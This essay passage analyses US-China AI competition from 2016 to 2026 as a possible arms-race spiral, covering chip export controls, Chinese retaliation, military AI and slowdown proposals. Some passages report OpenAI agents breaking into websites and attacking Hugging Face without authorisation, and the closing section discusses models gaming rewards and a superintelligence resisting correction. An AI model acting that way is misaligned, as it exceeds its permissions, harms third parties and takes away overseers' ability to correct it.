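Historians can avoid some of these problems by looking at individual decisions. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) reviewed eight turning points in American nuclear and missile defence policy since the late 1960s, using published and declassified documents and interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials from administrations of both parties. They accept that the two sides influenced each other but deny that the United States led the race, and they found no evidence that American restraint produced restraint elsewhere.

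Trachtenberg, who had been a senior Pentagon official under President Trump, and his colleagues wrote the review to answer critics of American nuclear modernisation. They published it through the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces. The former officials they interviewed knew American decisions at first hand but had less direct knowledge of why Moscow acted.

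Trachtenberg and colleagues build on the work of Colin Gray, a strategist who argued that each country's leaders have their own "strategic culture", formed by its history and goals. On this view, Soviet leaders may have wanted different things than Americans would have in their place. Hines's finding that Soviet strategists felt safe only with superiority supports Gray. But almost any decision can look like a product of culture in hindsight, so his idea is hard to test unless it predicts a government's decisions in advance.

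The review also relies on earlier research. In 1965 Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute saw only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet defence spending. The Pentagon's official history, completed in 1981, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any single explanation, whether action and reaction, a fixed Soviet plan or the momentum of technology. Its findings count against both McNamara's claim that reactions are inevitable and the idea that the Soviet Union ignored American weapons.

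Three of the review's examples bear most directly on restraint.

Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, said that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles contributed to the Soviet build-up because it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets. The Soviet Union did keep building after the American total stopped rising. But it had approved its two main missiles of the period by March 1963, and the Americans soon began to put more warheads on the missiles they had. The case shows that the American limit on launchers did not lead to a Soviet limit, but it does not show that the American limit contributed to the build-up, as Perle claimed.

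Franklin Miller, a former official, noted that Russia did not follow when the United States went back to one warhead on each ICBM. But Russia had agreed to give up its own multiple-warhead ICBMs only if the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, and the United States left it. Russia was therefore responding to American missile defences as well as to American ICBMs.

After the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Europe, the United States deployed Pershing II and cruise missiles there. A 1987 treaty eliminated all of them. Trachtenberg and colleagues credit the American deployment for the treaty. It probably gave Moscow something to bargain for, but the deployment was not the only cause, because by 1987 Gorbachev was in power and wanted to reduce nuclear forces.

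The eight turning points do not include the clearest case of unmatched restraint, the American renunciation of biological weapons. They also omit the pause in anti-satellite tests in the 1980s, when the US Congress answered a Soviet promise with a ban of its own. Because the Soviet Union moved first, the pause does not contradict the finding about American restraint, but it shows that one side's restraint could influence the other's.

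Many of the officials interviewed for the review quoted Harold Brown, who as defence secretary told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." A rival that behaves this way has a *b* of zero in Richardson's equations. Brown was defending a budget request, but Wohlstetter's figures support him on spending up to 1974.

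His remark is much less accurate for individual weapons. The Soviet Union cut its Moscow missile defence while the United States was developing MIRVs, and in the late 1980s it did not build most of its planned responses to SDI. Even Hines, whom Trachtenberg and colleagues cite in support, found that Soviet designers responded to American technical advances, while the needs of industry determined how many weapons were built. A country can therefore set its total budget without regard to its rival and still react to that rival when choosing what to build.

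## US and Chinese AI policy: moves and countermoves, 2016 to 2026

Companies develop most artificial intelligence (AI) to sell, and armed forces adapt it afterwards. Governments affect its progress mainly through funding, regulation and, since 2022, control over the supply of computer chips. Officials in Washington and Beijing have each cited the other side's progress as a reason for their own policies. The timing fits this explanation best for trade restrictions, which China has often answered within days, and less well for China's effort to make its own chips, which began years before the American controls.

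### The first national plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to match the leading nations in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government compared the match to Sputnik and told The New York Times that it had made a deep impression on politicians.

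AlphaGo's victory probably affected the urgency of China's 2017 AI plan more than the decision to have one. The Chinese government had included AI in its internet policy in 2015 and issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, only two months after the match. The 2017 plan also resembled reports that the Obama administration had published in October 2016. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition", but it also proposed using AI in farming, medicine and the care of an ageing population. Insofar as the plan was a reaction to the United States, it was a reaction to a company's success and a published strategy, not to a weapon.

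The American reaction to the Chinese plan is easier to trace. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commissioners wrote in their final report, in March 2021, that they took seriously China's aim of leading the world in AI. They recommended much higher federal spending, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a lead of at least two generations over China in chips. They thought the United States was still ahead and were reacting to what China might achieve within a decade. Several worked for companies that sold AI or computing to the government, so they also had a commercial reason to favour the spending.

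### What the chip controls restrict

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips and need more chips to run them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them with equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The US government could therefore try to slow China's AI development by cutting off its supply of chips.

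US controls on exports of advanced chips to China began on 7 October 2022. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the first rules as covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips. The bureau said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips for military advantage. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

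American officials imposed the controls to prevent an advantage they feared China would gain later, not to respond to any particular Chinese weapon. In that respect, the controls closely resemble preemptive weapons development.

The first version of the controls covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau replaced the connection-speed test with limits based on performance and on performance relative to chip size. It also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's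 *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

China has no comparable control over chips, but it dominates the supply of several minerals that go into them. The table pairs the later American steps with what China did next.

| US step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: more chips, equipment and countries | 20 October 2023: licences for exports of graphite |
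| 2 December 2024: high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 29 September 2025: the "Affiliates Rule", which covers firms at least half in the hands of companies already on a US blacklist | 9 October 2025: wide controls on rare earths and battery materials |
| 16 November 2026: limits on access through data centres abroad | 17 November 2026: threat of countermeasures, with none by 25 November |

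The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the 2024 ban as retaliation for the chip controls. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a Chinese spokesman presented the rare-earth measures partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule. The measures were so broad that officials must have prepared them earlier, so the American rule may have determined when Beijing used them. The main evidence linking the graphite licences to a US move is their timing.

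The two governments have also eased restrictions together. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea in late 2025, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China suspended its ban on the three minerals for about the same period. Each side could see whether the other was complying and could restore its own measure at once. Jervis expected cooperation to last under these conditions.

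### The effect on Chinese developers

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that came close to the best American ones. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons through problems step by step. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million, excluding the cost of earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that US chip export controls had failed.

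DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 was trained on chips that the first rules still allowed. DeepSeek's engineers also had to use part of each chip to manage the slow connections, which the unrestricted version would not have required. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

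The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, at the urging of Chinese officials, and had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. If that is right, the chip shortage delayed a leading Chinese developer by several months. It also pushed DeepSeek's engineers to get more out of the chips they had. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so other developers can use them.

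Chinese developers may also benefit from copying American work. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If the accusation is true, American progress speeds up Chinese AI development, much as designs from Los Alamos sped up the Soviet bomb program. Chip controls only partly prevent this.

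### The push for Chinese chips

China's government wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 204 billion in 2019, and a third of 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second, so spending was already rising before the 2022 controls and rose faster after them. Even the second fund may have been partly a reaction to US restrictions, because the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019.

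The controls changed how Chinese companies behaved more clearly than they changed how the Chinese government behaved. Chinese AI developers had preferred Nvidia's chips, which left Huawei with few customers for its own. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they had a reason to help Huawei improve. Chinese chipmakers also hurried to buy foreign equipment while they could. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023.

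Chinese chip production followed more slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that his policy worked, but Huawei had also relied on processors that TSMC made for intermediaries who hid the real buyer. This suggests that Chinese factories could not meet Huawei's needs.

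The United States has loosened its chip export controls twice, and these decisions are the closest thing to a test of how China responds to restraint. In July 2025 it again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that it had blocked in April, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. That December Trump agreed to license the more powerful H200. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

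Beijing therefore kept replacing American chips with domestic ones when the pressure eased. A government with its own reasons to build would have done this, but so would one that feared dependence. Beijing had little cause to trust the relaxation. Washington had banned the H20 chip and released it again within three months, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The episode does show that by 2025 the United States could not stop the Chinese programme just by reversing the controls.

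Richardson's equations can represent both effects. Suppose the American level stays at 20 and the Chinese level also starts at 20, with *b* = 0.5, *n* = 1 and *h* = 10.

| Stage | *n* | *h* | Chinese level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Chips become scarce and costly | 1.25 | 10 | 16 |
| Chinese leaders also find a new reason to spend | 1.25 | 15 | 20 |
| Chinese factories end the scarcity | 1 | 15 | 25 |

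The numbers are only illustrative. Supporters of the controls think the last stage is many years away and that the lead in the meantime is worth having. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, think the controls bring that stage closer. The evidence so far is that the controls have slowed Chinese developers and given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but those chipmakers do not yet make enough chips to replace the American ones.

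### The Manhattan Project proposal and the plans of 2025

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that is at least as capable as people at every mental task. It proposed long-term contracts for AI companies and first claim on materials. The commissioners presented this as a contest with China, but their report contained little evidence that Beijing had a similar programme. Roosevelt's advisers had also lacked proof of a German bomb project in 1939, but they were proposing a secret effort, whereas Chinese officials could read the commission's recommendation the day it appeared.

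A year later Trump ordered a more limited scheme, the Genesis Mission, to apply AI to scientific research using the government's data and supercomputers. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission did not aim to build general intelligence, which private companies were still pursuing.

Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, contained more than 90 measures to loosen regulation, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI to allies, along with stricter enforcement of the chip controls. China featured throughout as the main competitor. But technology companies had asked for lighter regulation and faster permits for their own reasons, so the rivalry may have made many of these measures easier to defend rather than caused them.

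Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and published a plan for international governance. The content was more of a response than the timing, since the conference takes place every summer and diplomats could not have drafted the plan in three days. Since Xi announced a first set of principles in October 2023, the day after the US issued new chip rules, China has used its governance proposals to object to barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. The proposals offer developing countries help with AI and would also make the US controls harder to justify.

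Chinese domestic policy looks less like a response to the United States. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life by 2027 and 2030. China could want this for economic growth regardless of what the United States did.

### Access through data centres abroad

The controls had also long allowed Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's chips to rent time on them in other countries over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms. That month the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump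 administration chose not to enforce it.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department repealed that rule and released a narrower one. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters or parent companies in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to chips already in place if their use changes, and to several data centres that share work. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well.

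The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, would have come to almost three times the limit.

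Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule was published on 19 November, so they have until mid-February 2027. Its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously told companies that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority.

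If fully enforced, the rule would remove up to two-fifths of the advanced computing power China was expected to have by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter controls, had forecast that nearly a third of the total would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Investors expected both a shortage and more use of Chinese-made chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent the next day, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent.

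Events in Washington explain the timing better than anything China had just done. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, an accusation Beijing called groundless. Trump's party had also just lost the midterm elections. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which suggested a dispute inside the government. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but American lawyers and reporters largely agreed with him on this point.

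China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Yet on 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. Trump had helped restore Huang to his post the day before the extension, though Chinese officials had probably planned it before then.

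According to the Straits Times, China was patient because Beijing wanted to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case of further chip restrictions. The suspension now ends about three weeks before the foreign data centres need their licences, so China will have to decide on it before the rule takes full effect.

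### Military AI

The Pentagon was working on military AI before China published its 2017 plan. In 2014 it began looking for new technology to offset Russian and Chinese advances in long-range weapons, and soon focused on AI and autonomous machines. Its best-known early project, Maven, started in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, at first for the war against the Islamic State. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers had studied these efforts closely and had been impressed by AlphaGo.

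Each side has since cited the other in public. In its 2019 defence white paper, China described the United States as seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and predicted that "intelligent" warfare was coming. In August 2023 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of them by the deadline.

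Hicks was responding to China's ships and missiles rather than its AI. Chinese officers want AI to find weak points in the networks that connect American forces and to speed up their own decisions. Either side might keep its programme even if the other abandoned military AI, because it would still face the conventional forces that worry it.

The speed of AI could itself drive a spiral. If one side's software recommends targets in seconds, officers on the other side have a reason to stop checking their own software's recommendations. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machines. He also said that researchers still lacked concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or prolong a war, so the danger is plausible but poorly understood.

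### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in writing. Trump and Xi then discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing hoped talking would forestall new tariffs and export controls.

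In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. The statements match closely, except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Neither statement defined "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

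The channel could let one government quickly explain an AI incident before the other responds dangerously. In 2026 OpenAI, an American developer, admitted that its AI agents had broken into websites without authorisation. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for an attack. The channel doesn't limit either side's AI, however, and would do little to ease fears about what the other is building.

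Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Americans released the chip rule. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first commitment would require a human to be involved even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

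The Chinese account is narrower still. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description, but it does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included such an agreement. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

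Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or merely approved it. Both armed forces say they want commanders to stay in charge, so they would give up little by making the promise. Its value would depend on whether it stopped either side from handing more decisions to computers for fear that the other was acting faster.

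According to news reports, the first session of the new dialogue was expected around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but neither the Global Times account of the leaders' meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, before the trade truce expires on 10 January. AI is one of the G20 summit's three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

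## Whether US and Chinese AI development is a spiral

American and Chinese politicians both describe AI as a contest between their countries. It is a spiral only to the extent that each side does more because of the other. The evidence for this is good in trade restrictions, where each government has responded to the other's moves, but weaker in AI development itself. American companies also race one another, and China's government has not clearly set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. So far, China's progress has mattered most as an argument against slowing down.

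### What each side says about the other

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports how politicians used China to argue against slowing down. The day after the essay was published, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would "lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about them.

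According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese commentators who thought that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal to do so both served to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American firms were finding it harder to stay ahead and wanted everyone else to slow down while they continued. A reader who accepts this could not be reassured by any American position on the speed of AI development.

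In an essay on 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

All these people were speaking to audiences at home. Johnson was resisting Democrats who wanted him to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards, and Chen's ministry gains from a sense of foreign danger. Their statements are better evidence of which arguments work in each country than of what its leaders privately believe.

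### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He did not propose to halt development. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

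1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

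Amodei combined this with a demand for tighter restrictions on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so they would have "breathing room" to slow down.

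Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If American companies delay reaching a critical level by a year and Chinese companies keep their old pace, the Chinese companies will reach it five months before the Americans. The plan therefore works only if China also slows down or something widens the gap. In a July 2026 letter, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, because it let Chinese developers partly get around the chip controls.

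The calculation may overstate the downside of an American slowdown. If Chinese developers learn from American models, slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. York made the same argument about Soviet scientists and the American hydrogen bomb test.

Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down but not about China. In January he told an audience in Davos that a slowdown was impossible because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). After the September essay, he told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

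### Why China may see a threat

Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to deny China the means to compete. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that this raised an obvious question for Beijing about what the cooperation would involve.

One precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. In a RAND study, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see a similar AI proposal as fair. The study is one of 43 works drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

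Beijing can also find grounds for suspicion in what Amodei has said about using a lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes a January 2026 essay in which he wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Amodei may want the lead mainly to buy time for safety, but, as in the dilemma Butterfield described, a Chinese official cannot know that a later government or company would use it so gently.

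In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thought the wording made matters worse. He doubted China would negotiate after being called a "grave danger", and suggested stressing what both countries stood to lose. Politer language might help a little, but the chip controls would harm China just as much.

Critics in the United States distrusted Anthropic for another reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep it in the lead. Ma made much the same point from Beijing.

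### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem intent on building superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public like a country in such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to groups in earlier arms races that had privileged information and gained from exaggerating a foreign threat, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

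Others expect China to be a committed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Beijing would go all out once its leaders understood the stakes. Chinese companies have shown ambition. Eddie Wu, who runs the technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, close to the best American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation.

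This is evidence that Chinese companies are capable and want to catch up, but not that the government is running a crash programme. Such a programme could exist without public signs, since the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers. But Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, and orders for the stronger H200 were few. A government that believed a few months could decide the future would probably have taken every chip on offer. China's choices look more like a long effort to become independent of American suppliers than a sprint. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that the United States would hardly have loosened its chip controls if it had been racing consistently.

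They also warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, which would be the same mechanism as in preemptive weapons development. A future Chinese crash programme would therefore not settle the argument, because Aschenbrenner could say he had predicted it and his critics could say the United States had provoked it. The date of the programme and what Chinese leaders said privately before ordering it would be better evidence of who was right than its existence.

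It is just as hard to show that China drives American development. Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety, and Karpf describes companies competing for customers and investors. In Richardson's equations, these motives belong in *g*. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other, but Johnson would lose his main argument against making them slow down.

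### Whether AI is a weapon

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, rejected the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it was too small to count as an arms race. But he thought countries faced an ordinary security dilemma, in which fear of falling behind could lead them to cut testing short and deploy unsafe systems. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree with him about AI as a whole, but accept that an arms race in military AI is possible.

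In Davos, Amodei likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison reflects how much harm he thinks AI could do, but most buyers of such chips have no military purpose.

Jervis thought the dilemma most severe when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence, and AI is general enough to serve both purposes. For example, the owner of a model that finds software flaws can either repair or exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could disagree widely about who is ahead. Experts also disagree on whether AI would favour attack. Some fear that it could find hidden submarines and destroy a country's ability to retaliate, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by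 a superintelligence.

A general technology is also harder to give up. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because they had little military value and no civilian use. A country that renounced advanced AI might lose new medicines and economic growth as well as military power.

### How much a lead is worth

The race would matter less if nobody could stay ahead. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Qi cites 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*. These percentages compare test results and do not translate directly into a lead in months or military strength. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how slightly better models would lead to military domination. He points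 out that factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

The best answer to him is that AI may speed up its own development. Suppose research becomes ten times faster once models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader. By then the leader will have made as much progress as 70 months would have brought at the old pace. Theft, distillation and published methods would reduce this gap. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very tight security would leave rival AI teams close behind.

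A small lead today is therefore worth little unless AI begins to improve itself rapidly. But Amodei thinks rapid self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, so the same development that made a lead valuable would also make using it more dangerous.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three, arguing that advantages vanish within months, that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability, and that unregulated models would give hostile states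 and terrorists new tools. If each country drops its rules to keep up with the others, all become more vulnerable.

American politicians do use the argument he describes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters said that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law. The race argument's effect is less clear, since technology companies would have opposed many of the same rules without it.

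Abiri's first point can also support the race argument. If two per cent separates the countries, an American official may worry that even a slight delay would lose the lead. His case therefore depends more on his second point, which relies partly on environmental rules for cars. Those rules may not resemble safety tests that delay a model for months. A simpler objection to the race argument is that China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the government, although its rules are largely about political content.

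### If the winner could lose control

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose a race, that the race might lead to war, and that people might lose control of what they build. Only the last danger is new. Developers train models by rewarding them for results, and models sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody intended. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could resist correction and harm people while pursuing those goals, whichever country built it. Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

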